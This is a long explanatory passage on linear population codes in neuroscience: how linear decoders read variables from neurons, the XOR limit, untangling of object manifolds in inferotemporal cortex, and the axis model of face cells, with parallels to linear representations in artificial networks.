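# Linear population codes in neuroscience and their parallel in artificial neural networks

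## What does it mean to read information from neurons with a linear decoder?

A linear population code is a pattern of activity across many neurons from which a weighted sum can recover some variable, such as the direction in which an animal is about to move its arm or the identity of an object in view. Neuroscientists look for such codes by recording from a few dozen to a few thousand neurons and fitting a linear decoder, a formula that estimates the variable from the recorded activity. They have found such codes in the visual, motor and prefrontal areas of the cortex and in the hippocampus. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, including language models, fit the same kind of decoder to the networks' units, and many suspect that these networks also represent concepts linearly.

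### Firing rates and population space

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and vary little in size. The number and timing of a neuron's spikes change from moment to moment. Its firing rate is the number of spikes in a time window divided by the length of the window, so eight spikes in 200 milliseconds is a rate of 40 spikes per second. Most work on linear codes uses firing rates, even though they leave out the exact timing of the spikes, which may carry information of its own.

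To find out what drives a neuron, an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus and plots the neuron's average firing rate against it, which gives the neuron's tuning curve. A cell in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive visual signals, might fire 40 spikes per second for a vertical bar and 5 for a horizontal one, with a smooth fall in between. For decades, most theories of the cortex took such cells as the model and assumed that each neuron responds to one feature. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, trace that assumption to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's descriptions of cells in the visual cortex. They judge that single-feature neurons are more the exception than the rule, found mainly where signals enter the cortex from the senses and leave it for the muscles.

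The firing rate of even a sharply tuned cell is ambiguous. A rate of 20 spikes per second might come from a bar that leans a little to the left, one that leans equally far to the right, or a faint vertical bar. A second cell whose curve peaks at another tilt removes some of the ambiguity, and a hundred cells remove more, so it helps to treat the neurons together. The rates of N neurons in one time window form a list, r = (r₁, r₂, …, r_N), and this list is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, apply this description to the eye. About a million ganglion cells carry signals from the retina to the brain, so each glance produces one point in a space of about a million dimensions. Lines, distances and angles in that space obey the same algebra as in two or three dimensions. Neurons are also noisy, so showing the same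 picture fifty times produces fifty slightly different points clustered around an average.

### The linear decoder

A linear decoder estimates a variable from population activity by the rule

estimate = w·r + b = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N + b,

where each neuron has a fixed weight w and b is a constant. For a continuous variable, such as the speed of a hand, the sum is itself the estimate. For a yes-or-no variable only its sign matters. Suppose that one neuron fires more when a pattern drifts to the right and another when it drifts to the left. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0, rates of 30 and 12 give 18, a positive number, and the decoder's answer is "right". Geometrically, the points that score exactly zero form a boundary: a line when there are two neurons, a flat plane when there are three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent, a hyperplane, beyond that. The list of weights,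 seen as an arrow, stands at right angles to the boundary.

The weights are fitted to data. An experimenter might record 200 trials, half with rightward and half with leftward motion, and set 40 of them aside at random. An algorithm then searches for the w and b that work best on the other 160. For a continuous variable, the usual method is least squares, which minimises the sum over trials of (w·r + b − y)², where y is the true value on each trial. For categories, the common choices are logistic regression and the support vector machine, which penalise trials that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Most fits also penalise large weights. The experimenter then tests the decoder, with w and b fixed, on the 40 held-out trials, repeats the whole procedure with other random splits, and averages the results.

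The held-out trials matter because a decoder with many weights can fit its training trials even when the neurons carry no information about the variable. With 200 neurons, the decoder has 201 adjustable numbers and only 160 training trials to fit. Barring coincidences in the data, some choice of weights fits every training trial exactly, even if the experimenter assigned the labels "left" and "right" by tossing a coin. With coin-toss labels, that decoder would score 100 per cent on the training trials and about 50 per cent on new ones. A variable therefore counts as linearly decodable only if the decoder beats chance on held-out trials.

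DiCarlo and Cox give two reasons for restricting the decoder to a weighted sum, even though modern machine learning offers far more powerful decoders. First, a single neuron could plausibly compute a thresholded weighted sum in one step, with the strengths of its synapses (the junctions through which it receives signals) as the weights. Second, an unrestricted decoder would blur the distinction they care about most, between information that is present and information in a usable format. The retina's activity already contains whatever distinguishes one face from another, since everything the brain learns by sight passes through it, yet no weighted sum of retinal activity can tell two faces apart across changes of pose and lighting. A linear decoder therefore tests how much processing the brain still has to do before an answer is available.

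### What a weighted sum cannot read

Two neurons are enough to show the limits of linear decoding. *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind* (Miller and Fusi, 2013) discusses an experiment in which monkeys learned pairs of pictures, then saw two pictures one after the other and reported whether they made a pair. In the simplest version, the cue is A or B, the second picture is A′ or B′, and the correct pairs are A with A′ and B with B′. Suppose, for illustration, that neuron 1 fires at 30 spikes per second for cue A and 10 for cue B, and that neuron 2 fires at 30 for A′ and 10 for B′.

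| Cue and second picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Correct answer | −r₁ − r₂ + 2r₃ + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | 30 | 30 | 30 | match | +10 |
| A, B′ | 30 | 10 | 10 | no match | −10 |
| B, A′ | 10 | 30 | 10 | no match | −10 |
| B, B′ | 10 | 10 | 10 | match | +10 |

If we ignore neuron 3 for now, the four conditions sit at the corners of a square. A decoder can read the cue from r₁ − 20, which is positive for A and negative for B. It can also use r₁ + r₂ − 50 to pick out the combination of A with A′. Two groups of points are linearly separable when a straight boundary divides them, as in both of these cases.

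A linear decoder cannot separate the matching conditions from the mismatched ones. The two matching pairs lie at opposite corners of the square, and so do the two mismatched pairs, so no straight line puts the matching pairs on one side and the mismatched pairs on the other. For any weights, the scores of the two matching conditions add up to 40w₁ + 40w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two mismatched conditions. A working decoder would need the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. In this pattern, called exclusive-or (XOR), the answer depends on whether two things agree, and neither of them alone is informative. *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* explains that the same limit applies to a simple model neuron that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold.

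Neuron 3 solves the problem because it fires at 30 only when A and A′ occur together. This lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, so a flat boundary can separate the two groups. The last column of the table gives one decoder that works. A simple circuit can produce this response. In the circuits that Tye and colleagues describe, two input neurons, one for each variable, converge on a third that stays silent until their combined input crosses a threshold. Here, a threshold of 50 on r₁ + r₂ would work, with the response added to a resting rate of 10.

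Neurons that respond to more than one variable have mixed selectivity, which can be linear or nonlinear, and the difference affects whether a linear decoder can read the match. A neuron whose rate was the average of neurons 1 and 2 would have linear mixed selectivity. It would fire at 30, 20, 20 and 10 in the four conditions. Adding it would tilt the square in the enlarged space, but the four points would still lie in one plane and the match would stay unreadable. Neuron 3 has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because no weighted sum of cue and second picture reproduces its rates. How common such cells are seems to depend on the area and the task. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* reports that every neuron it analysed in V2, the second visual area, responded to combinations of three stimulus features in a way that their separate effects did not explain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity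 in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in two areas that serve cognitive tasks.

### Four claims behind the word "linear"

An artificial neural network also computes with populations of units. The activations of the units in a layer form a list of numbers, which is a point in the layer's activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is that these networks represent concepts as directions in that space. In the standard example, the step from a language model's vector for "king" to its vector for "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all of a network's features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model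 Representations* (2026) gives a formula in which the network's state is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is several claims under one name. Neuroscientists use the word "linear" just as loosely, for at least four different claims.

The weakest is decodability: some weighted sum of the recorded activity gives the value of the variable on held-out trials.

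Additive encoding, unlike decoding, describes how a single neuron's firing rate depends on features of the stimulus or task. A neuron encodes additively when its rate is a weighted sum of those features, rate = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c. Neurons 1 and 2 in the table do this, but neuron 3 does not. The match became linearly decodable only when neuron 3 was included, so linear decodability can depend on some neurons being non-additive.

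A constant shift means that when the variable changes, the activity of the whole population moves in the same direction, whatever else is true at the time. This is the property in the king-and-queen illustration. It follows from additive encoding, because if each cell's rate is a sum of contributions from different features, a change in one feature changes the rates by the same amounts whatever the other features are. A variable can be decodable without producing a constant shift, as in the following example with two neurons and four stimuli, again with invented rates.

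| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 2r₁ + r₂ − 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 10 | 10 | −30 |
| Red square | 30 | 10 | +10 |
| Blue circle | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Blue square | 10 | 50 | +10 |

The decoder in the last column classifies shape correctly for every stimulus. Changing the circle to a square raises neuron 1 by 20 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged when the stimulus is red, and does the reverse when it is blue, so the two shifts are orthogonal. A decoder fit only on the red stimuli will rely on neuron 1, with a rule such as r₁ − 20. It labels both blue stimuli as circles, so its accuracy on them is 50%, which is chance. Decodability only requires each shift to have a positive component along the decoder's weights, so one decoder can read shape correctly even when the shifts point in quite different directions.

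*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with conditions scattered at random in firing-rate space. A decoder trained on some trials from every condition can read the variable, but a decoder tested on a condition left out of its training performs at chance. Ordinary held-out testing cannot reveal this difference because the held-out trials come from conditions that were also used in training.

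Between the two extremes, accuracy falls gradually. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures how closely the two shifts align by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. The paper derives an approximate error rate of Φ(−d × cosine) for a decoder that uses the red shift as its weights and then classifies blue stimuli, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is half the distance between the two blue averages, in units of the noise along the decoder's direction. The formula assumes that the noise is roughly bell-shaped and that the decoder's cut-off has been moved to the midpoint between the two blue averages. When d is 2, the error rate is about 2 per cent for parallel shifts, 16 per cent for a cosine of 0.5, and 50 per cent for a cosine of 0.

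The small table also shows that a decoder's weights differ from a shift in activity, since the weights are 2 and 1 and neither shift points in the direction (2, 1). Yao and colleagues explain the difference with a change of coordinates. If an experimenter recorded neuron 2 in units twice as large, its part of every shift would halve, while its weight would have to double to keep the decoder's output the same. "Coding direction" here always means the shift.

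The strongest claim is that the brain's own circuits use that direction to produce behaviour. In the example, suppose that the cells driving the animal's response receive input from neuron 2 alone. When the stimuli are red, an experimenter can read shape perfectly from neuron 1, but the animal's behaviour will not depend on neuron 1 at all. Lee and colleagues find that papers on language models often fail to distinguish between the formation of a readable representation and its use by the rest of the network. Showing that a representation is used requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activity and observe what happens to the output.

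A linear decoder can also miss information that a neural circuit might be able to use. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* examines a navigation task in which the rewarded direction is the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder cannot read this direction from cells that each respond to only one cue, but neural circuits may be capable of nonlinear readout, and such a circuit could recover the direction from the same cells.

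## How does visual cortex make object identity linearly readable?

Primates recognise objects mainly through the ventral visual stream, a chain of cortical areas running from the back of the brain along its underside. Signals from the retina arrive in V1, the primary visual cortex, and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). V1 neurons respond to small patterns in specific places, such as an edge at a particular angle. Many IT neurons respond to complex shapes, such as faces, despite some change in position and size. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) review the evidence that recognition depends on this pathway in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* Damage to IT can impair the ability to distinguish complex objects, though some experiments found mild deficits or none. Artificially activating IT neurons biases what a monkey reports seeing.

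Monkeys respond to the object in a newly shown picture after about 250 milliseconds, and people after about 350. Allowing for the time the movement takes, DiCarlo and colleagues conclude that the visual processing needs less than 200 milliseconds. Recognition is hard because the object may appear anywhere, at any size, in any pose and against any background, so the retina almost never receives the same image twice.

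### Tangled manifolds

Each of these variations moves the point in population space that corresponds to the image. Turning a face from side to side and up and down moves the point over a curved two-dimensional sheet, and changes in position, size and lighting add further dimensions. The full set of population responses to one object is its object manifold. DiCarlo and Cox compare the retinal manifolds of two faces to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, but no flat boundary can separate them, so no weighted sum of retinal activity can tell the faces apart. DiCarlo and Cox call such manifolds tangled and propose that the ventral stream untangles them in stages, until a flat boundary can separate them in IT.

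A toy retina shows how tangling arises and what removes it. Suppose five light-sensitive cells sit in a ring, each either on (1) or off (0). Object A lights two neighbouring cells, and object B lights two cells with one dark cell between them. Each object can appear at any of five positions, and across those positions it lights every cell exactly twice. The scores of any linear decoder therefore add up to the same total for both objects, 2(w₁ + … + w₅) + 5b, so no linear decoder can separate them, for the same reason as in the exclusive-or pattern.

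Now add five neurons that each fire only when two particular neighbouring cells are both on. Object A always activates exactly one of them and object B activates none, so the sum of their responses identifies the object wherever it appears. The new neurons are selective for a conjunction of features, and summing their responses makes the result tolerant of changes in position. DiCarlo and Cox trace the summing step to Hubel and Wiesel, who observed that complex cells in visual cortex can pool signals from simpler cells. Modellers have since extended the idea to higher areas, including IT.

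In the toy example, the five conjunction neurons still indicate where object A is, but their sum does not. Textbook accounts of IT describe neurons like the sum, which respond to one object and ignore everything else about the image. A population of such neurons would shrink each manifold to a single point. DiCarlo and Cox argue that the brain does better to flatten the manifolds and keep them apart. They simulated 500 neurons that each clearly preferred one of two faces but had only limited tolerance to changes of view. The two manifolds were flat sheets aligned with each other, so some directions in the space separated the faces and others gave the pose. A simulated V1 of the same size left the manifolds tangled. The simulation illustrates a useful format but doesn't explain how the brain reaches it, because DiCarlo and Cox set the IT-like neurons' tuning by hand and did not know how to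 compute such responses from an image.

They did suggest two possible mechanisms. V1 has roughly 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, and spreading the data over a larger space can make it easier to find a flat boundary between objects. The brain could also learn from ordinary viewing which changes in an image don't affect the object's identity, because images that follow one another within a fraction of a second usually show the same object.

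### Decoding objects from IT

*Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a weighted sum of IT activity can identify objects. Two monkeys viewed 77 greyscale pictures from eight categories, such as faces, vehicles and food, while spikes were recorded at more than 300 sites in IT, mostly from small clusters of neurons. A linear classifier received each site's spike counts in four 50-millisecond bins, starting 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. On held-out presentations, a classifier with 256 sites chose the right category 94 per cent of the time (chance was 12.5 per cent) and the right picture 72 per cent of the time (chance was 1.3 per cent). With 100 sites, the figures were 81 and 49 per cent. Even a single 12.5-millisecond bin, in which most sites fired no spikes, gave 70 per cent accuracy for category.

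The result most relevant to untangling comes from another 71 sites. Hung and colleagues fitted the classifier to pictures at one size and position, then tested it on the same pictures at half or double the size, or shifted to the side. Accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. A boundary fitted to one patch of each manifold therefore worked on other patches, which would not happen if the manifolds curled around one another.

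Hung and colleagues also tried classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, and with more than 64 sites these did no better than the linear ones. This suggests that IT already holds most of its category information in a linear format. The test may have missed a modest gain from nonlinear decoding, since flexible classifiers need more data and each picture was shown only about ten times.

DiCarlo and Cox report that the same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, so the classifier alone could not explain the recognition. A classifier could use V1 activity to distinguish the objects at one fixed position, but it would not generalize to other positions. This control depends on how accurate the model of V1 is. The pictures were also not matched for brightness or contrast, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that simple properties like these reveal part of the category.

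Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (‘Invariance’) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared recordings from V4 and IT and found that the IT population is both more selective for conjunctions of features and more tolerant of changes that preserve identity. These two increases correspond to the two steps of the toy example. A neuron that requires a conjunction responds to fewer images, while a more tolerant neuron responds to more. Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance*, concluded that the two increases balance, which keeps responses about equally sparse at each stage.

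V4 has its own linear codes for simpler properties. Most V4 sites respond more strongly to natural-looking texture than to noise, but they also respond to contrast, so a strong response from one site could be due to either. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports that a linear decoder reliably tells low-contrast texture from high-contrast noise after the part of the population response that lies along the contrast direction is removed.

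High decoding accuracy in IT does not show that IT activity accounts for what a viewer recognises, so Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, looked for a match between decoded IT activity and human behaviour. They made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional models, varying each object's position, size and pose and placing it on an unrelated background. More than 100 people took part in 64 recognition tests, from telling boats from other things to telling one car from seven others. For each test they computed d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), a score that corrects for guessing, where Z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who answers "boat" to 84 per cent of the boats and 16 per cent of the other objects scores about 2, and a guesser scores 0.

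Majaj and colleagues then tested which readouts would do well and badly on the same tests as people. Readouts of the image's pixels, a simulated V1 and the recorded V4 neurons predicted the human pattern very poorly. Weighted sums of IT neurons' average firing rates over 100 milliseconds, with weights learned separately for each task, predicted it closely. Using finer spike timing, correlations between neurons or a readout constrained by IT's known face-selective patches did not improve the prediction, though the researchers do not claim to have ruled out such schemes.

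Extrapolating from hundreds of recording sites, they estimate that about 60,000 IT neurons would match both human accuracy and the pattern of human scores across tests. The comparison also assumes that monkeys and people find the same tests difficult, and it uses average scores per test, so the neural predictions and human performance could still differ on individual images.

The flattening idea, unlike complete invariance, predicts that IT keeps information about position and size. Hung and colleagues could read both coarsely from the same sites that gave category. Later recordings with the 5,760-image set showed that position, size and pose are more readable from IT than from earlier areas. The position result is surprising because V1 neurons have small receptive fields and should signal position precisely. The likely reason is that an edge's location is easy to read in V1, but locating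 an object on a cluttered background requires knowing which edges belong to it.

### How many objects can a population separate?

In *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015) developed a theory that measures how untangled object manifolds are. It considers P object manifolds in the space of N neurons, each randomly labeled plus or minus. When P and N are large, a flat boundary separating the plus manifolds from the minus manifolds almost always exists if P/N is below a critical ratio, and almost never exists if P/N is above it. This critical ratio is the capacity, the number of objects per neuron that a linear decoder can separate.

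If every manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, so 200 neurons can handle 400 objects. Now suppose that each object varies in one respect, such as contrast, and that its responses form a straight segment. Let R be half the segment's length divided by the distance of its centre from the origin. Chung and colleagues show that, for randomly placed segments,

1/capacity = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R.

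For R = 1 the capacity is 1, so 200 neurons can separate 200 objects. This is because a segment lies on the correct side of a boundary whenever both its ends do, and at R = 1 the two ends behave like unrelated random points. Separating 200 segments is then the same problem as separating 400 points.

As R grows without limit, the capacity falls to 2/3, or about 133 objects. An infinitely long line crosses every flat boundary that is not parallel to it, so the decoder's weight vector must be perpendicular to all P lines. This leaves 200 − P dimensions, which can separate 2(200 − P) points. Setting P = 2(200 − P) gives 133.

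Capacity falls as objects vary in more directions. For balls of radius 1 in D dimensions it is 2/(D + 1), so 200 neurons can handle 80 objects that vary in four ways and 40 that vary in nine. When D is large and the radius R is not too small, the capacity is roughly (1 + 1/R²)/D. An extension of the theory covers real manifolds, which are neither segments nor balls, by assigning an effective radius and dimension to a manifold of any shape. It also covers correlation between manifolds. If their centres cluster together in population space, the capacity falls.

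Researchers have used the extended theory to follow manifolds through deep image-recognition networks, where they can measure every unit. In one analysis, they used photographs from 50 categories and a trained AlexNet, an early and much-studied network. They treated the network's responses to the most typical pictures of each category as one manifold. In the raw pixels, capacity was about what it would be if the pictures had random category labels. It rose through the layers, mostly in the last few.

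The average effective dimension fell from more than 40 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer, the radius fell from just over 1 to about 0.8, and the centres became less correlated. According to the approximate formula, going from a dimension of 40 and a radius of 1 to a dimension of 20 and a radius of 0.8 raises capacity from 0.05 to about 0.13, or from 10 to about 26 categories for every 200 units.

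VGG-16 and ResNet-50 showed similar trends. AlexNet with random weights showed no improvement at any layer, so the network's depth and wiring alone do not account for the result. The step that sets negative values to zero usually shrank the radius and the correlations but raised the dimension. Pooling lowered the radius and dimension and usually raised the correlations. The researchers predicted similar changes along the brain's visual areas. Testing this requires recordings from large populations of neurons while an animal views many objects under many conditions.

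### Hard images take longer

Manifold theory describes a fixed set of responses, but activity in IT keeps changing after it begins. One team tested whether some images need more processing than others. They compared two monkeys with AlexNet on 1,320 images and chose 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did much better than the network, and 149 control images, on which the monkeys and the network did about equally well. They then recorded from 424 sites in IT and fitted a new set of linear decoders for every 10-millisecond window. For each image, they found when the decoders first matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images.

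Signals about the two kinds of image reached IT at the same time, so the 30-millisecond delay arose after the first response. AlexNet passes signals in one direction only, whereas the cortex also has recurrent connections, which run back to earlier areas and between neurons in the same area. The team concluded that recurrence helps the ventral stream solve the harder images. The length of the delay fits that conclusion, because DiCarlo and Cox estimated that each cortical stage takes about 20 milliseconds, which leaves time for short loops within IT or with a neighbouring area but hardly enough for signals to return to V1 and come back up.

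The evidence for recurrence is indirect, because the team did not switch off any recurrent connections. Much deeper one-way networks also predicted the late IT responses better than AlexNet did, so the delay is most directly evidence of extra processing steps. The brain could plausibly get these steps through recurrent circuits, which reuse the same neurons.

Decoders fitted to the early part of the response did not work on the late part. Object identity may be linearly readable throughout, but the weights needed to decode it change within a few tens of milliseconds. Dehaqani, Vahabie and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal dynamics of visual category representation in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, found that IT neurons represent middle-level categories such as human faces earlier than broad ones such as animals or narrow ones such as the identity of a face. *Object decoding with attention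 in inferior temporal cortex* describes recordings from about 200 neurons in monkeys that viewed three objects at once. Before the monkeys attended to one of the objects, the neurons carried far less information about each object than when it appeared alone.

### Would any good visual system do this?

Linear readability may be unavoidable in any animal that recognises objects, because the animal eventually has to act on what it sees. If the neurons that trigger the action compute thresholded weighted sums, object identity must already be linearly readable from their inputs. Finding such a code somewhere in the brain would then be expected.

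Results from other systems partly support this. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports that decoding of objects across changes in position, size and rotation improves from V1 to a lateral area called LL in rats. Trained image networks show a similar progression. Separability alone means little, however, because a decoder with enough weights can fit any grouping of its training data. The 256 sites in Hung and colleagues' experiment gave 1,024 numbers per presentation, far more than the 77 pictures.

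The argument does not predict where the readable code will appear or how far a decoder will generalise. V4 belongs to the same successful visual system, but weighted sums of its activity predicted human performance poorly. Decoders trained on IT activity still worked at sizes and positions absent from their training. Practice with particular objects does not seem to explain that tolerance. Hung and colleagues compared objects the monkeys had seen thousands of times with new objects and found no difference in how well individual sites tolerated changes of size and position, though the comparison covered only 13 sites.

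Position and size can be read from IT, although a system built only to name objects could discard them. A layered network trained only to categorise objects also made both more readable in its later layers. Learning to recognise objects in stages may therefore be enough to produce the whole pattern, in which case the IT results reflect that kind of learning more than anything peculiar to the cortex. Hung and colleagues also caution that the brain need not use the same readout, or rely on IT neurons alone.

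## Do face cells measure position along an axis?

The decoding results from IT don't show what each neuron contributes, because object identity can be linearly readable from populations made of very different kinds of cells. Researchers have looked most closely at single cells in the face patches, small regions of macaque IT where face-selective neurons cluster. They locate the patches in each animal with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and then guide electrodes into them. Most recordings come from ML and MF, in the middle of IT, and from AM, which is further forward, receives input from ML, and seems to be the last stage of face processing in IT. Faces are alike enough that a short list of numbers can describe any of them, which is much harder for objects in general.

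### The axis model

According to the axis model, the firing rate of a face cell is

r = c·f + c₀,

where f is a list of numbers describing the face, c is the cell's list of weights, and c₀ is a constant. This is an encoding model, since it predicts activity from the stimulus. The direction of c in the space of facial features is the cell's preferred axis. The cell's rate depends only on how far along this axis a face lies.

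On an older view, a cell prefers one particular face, its exemplar, and fires less the more a face differs from it. An invented example shows how to tell an exemplar cell from an axis cell. Suppose every face is described by the distance between its eyes and the roundness of its chin, both measured relative to the average face. The axis cell has weights (4, 3) and a constant of 20, so it fires at 4 times the eye distance plus 3 times the chin roundness plus 20. The exemplar cell prefers the face at (4, 3) and fires at 45 minus 5 times the distance from that face.

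| Face (eye distance, chin) | Axis cell | Exemplar cell |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the average face | 20 | 20 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 25 | 25 |
| (4, 3), the exemplar | 45 | 45 |
| (3, −4) | 20 | 10 |
| (−3, 4) | 20 | 10 |

The top three faces lie on the preferred axis, along which both cells' responses rise. The bottom two lie at right angles to it, on opposite sides of the average face. The axis cell responds to them exactly as it does to the average face, while the exemplar cell's rate falls off on both sides, giving a bell-shaped curve. Only responses in the orthogonal directions can therefore distinguish the models.

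If face cells follow the axis model, a linear decoder can recover the features. If a second axis cell has weights (−3, 4) and the same constant, the eye distance is (4(r₁ − 20) − 3(r₂ − 20))/25, whatever the chin looks like. To recover 50 features, a decoder needs at least 50 cells with linearly independent axes, and more if the cells are noisy. Each feature also shifts the responses by a fixed amount per unit, so widening the eyes by one unit always changes the responses of these two cells by (4, −3).

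### Two thousand faces and 205 cells

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested the model in two macaques. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 face photographs and used the landmarks' positions to describe each face's shape. They then warped each photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, which left an image of what they call appearance, including complexion and texture. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each. Every point in the resulting 50-dimensional space corresponds to a realistic face, so they could generate 2,000 new faces at random and show each one to the monkeys several times.

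To find a cell's preferred axis, Chang and Tsao averaged the features of all the faces, counting each face once for every spike it evoked. The random faces were spread evenly around the average face, so features that did not affect the cell canceled out. Each cell was tuned to about six of the 50 features on average. Cells in ML and MF responded mostly to shape, and cells in AM mostly to appearance. In all three areas, firing rose steadily along the preferred axis, from its lowest rate at one end to its highest at the other.

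The tuning of AM cells was almost flat in the orthogonal directions. Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar cells with matching noise and selectivity, and these gave clear bell-shaped curves. Tuning in the orthogonal directions was nearly flat even for AM cells that fire for only a few faces, which earlier researchers had thought might represent particular people. Few faces drove these cells because their firing rose steeply near one end of the axis. Since changes in the orthogonal directions hardly affect their firing, the few faces that excite such a cell often look nothing alike. In the toy example, the faces (7, −1) and (1, 7) both make the axis cell fire at 45.

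Chang and Tsao then used the model to design new stimuli. While still recording from a cell, they calculated its axis and synthesised 144 faces that varied evenly along the axis and along one orthogonal direction. Across 22 cells, the variation in response along the orthogonal direction was on average 8.5 per cent of the variation along the axis.

They also compared how well the two models predict firing. For 32 cells, they fitted each model using 1,900 faces and tested it on 100 others. The axis model explained 57 per cent of the variance in the responses and the exemplar model 42 per cent. Noise limits any model to about 71 per cent, which they estimated by predicting half of a cell's trials from the other half. Both models included a final nonlinear step, so the comparison supports a single axis but does not require firing to rise in a straight line along it.

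Decoding worked as the model predicts. Chang and Tsao fitted a linear regression on 1,999 faces to predict the 50 features from the firing rates of all 205 cells, then applied it to the one face left out. They could redraw the face from the decoded features. Choosing the closest match among 40 candidates gave the right face about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. They also recorded how 46 AM cells responded to faces in profile. A single set of weights fitted to both views identified frontal and profile faces well above chance.

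The researchers recorded the cells in this decoder at different times and combined the results afterwards. The data therefore lack the trial-to-trial fluctuations that neighbouring neurons share, which a real readout would have to handle.

The press reported that the study had "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces. Rossion and Taubert (2017) dispute that claim. They point out that researchers had long proposed that populations of IT cells encode individual faces, and they argue that the alternative of one neuron per face is a straw man. Their objection challenges the novelty of the population code, but it has less force against the finding of flat tuning. Chang and Tsao compared their cells with exemplar cells whose responses fall off gradually, and a population of such cells would also be a distributed code. Both sides agree that IT does not need one neuron per person, though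 Chang and Tsao mention cells in the human hippocampus that respond to pictures, the written name and the voice of one individual.

One advantage of axis cells is that a few of them can distinguish many faces. Chang and Tsao trained a simple network to pick out one face from 200 using ten input cells. Axis cells gave better results than exemplar cells once the faces varied in more than three dimensions. Chang and Tsao compare the scheme to colour vision, where three signals for red, green and blue replace a great many cells that each prefer one hue.

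### A space for all objects

Chang and Tsao used landmarks to measure the shape and appearance of faces, but objects in general share no landmarks. Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, therefore took features from AlexNet. They fed it pictures of 51 objects, each from 24 angles, and applied principal component analysis to the activity of a late layer called fc6. Fifty components captured 85 per cent of the variance in that layer and served as the object space.

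Cells in other parts of IT also followed the axis model in this space. Their firing rose along one axis and was nearly flat in the orthogonal direction with the most variation. When Bao and colleagues added squared terms to allow for curvature, the coefficients of those terms averaged about 3 per cent of the linear ones. On average, the axis model explained 49 per cent of the variance, out of the 88 per cent that noise would allow. This is a little over half of the explainable variance, compared with 80 per cent for Chang and Tsao's face cells in their own face space. A linear decoder applied to 482 cells recovered enough of the features to reconstruct many objects approximately.

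Cells also cluster anatomically by preferred axis, forming four networks according to the first two components of their axes. The same map recurs at three stages of IT. Faces occupy one quadrant of the plane defined by these components. On this account, a face patch is the part of the map where the axes point towards that quadrant, and its cells should respond to anything that lies there. Bao and colleagues built artificial images that fall in the face quadrant but don't resemble real faces, and functional MRI showed the same four-part arrangement with these images.

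Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, found further evidence of a general code. They recorded responses in and around the face patches to hundreds of objects. A cell's graded responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and colour and simple shape did not explain this relationship. The non-face responses also provided information about the cell's tuning beyond what its responses to faces provided. Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues (2022) note that face neurons also respond somewhat to clocks, fruit and single eyes, so these neurons may be selective for visual features that faces happen to have.

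If a face cell has one axis in a general object space, an experimenter should get the same estimate of that axis from any large set of pictures. Chang and Tsao used only faces, so they could not test this.

### Axes that turn during the response

Two later studies found that a cell's preferred axis can change with what the animal sees and with the time since the picture appeared. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces in monkeys. The researchers recorded from AM and from two face patches beyond it, PR in the perirhinal cortex and TP at the tip of the temporal lobe. They showed the monkeys 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces and 36 familiar ones, which the animals had seen in person or daily in pictures and videos for at least a month.

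For each cell, She and colleagues estimated the axis from 964 unfamiliar faces. They then compared it with the axis from 36 familiar faces and the axis from 36 unfamiliar faces left out of the first estimate. The axes matched at first, but from 105 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the axis for familiar faces in AM diverged from the one for unfamiliar faces. The same change appeared later in PR and was much weaker in TP.

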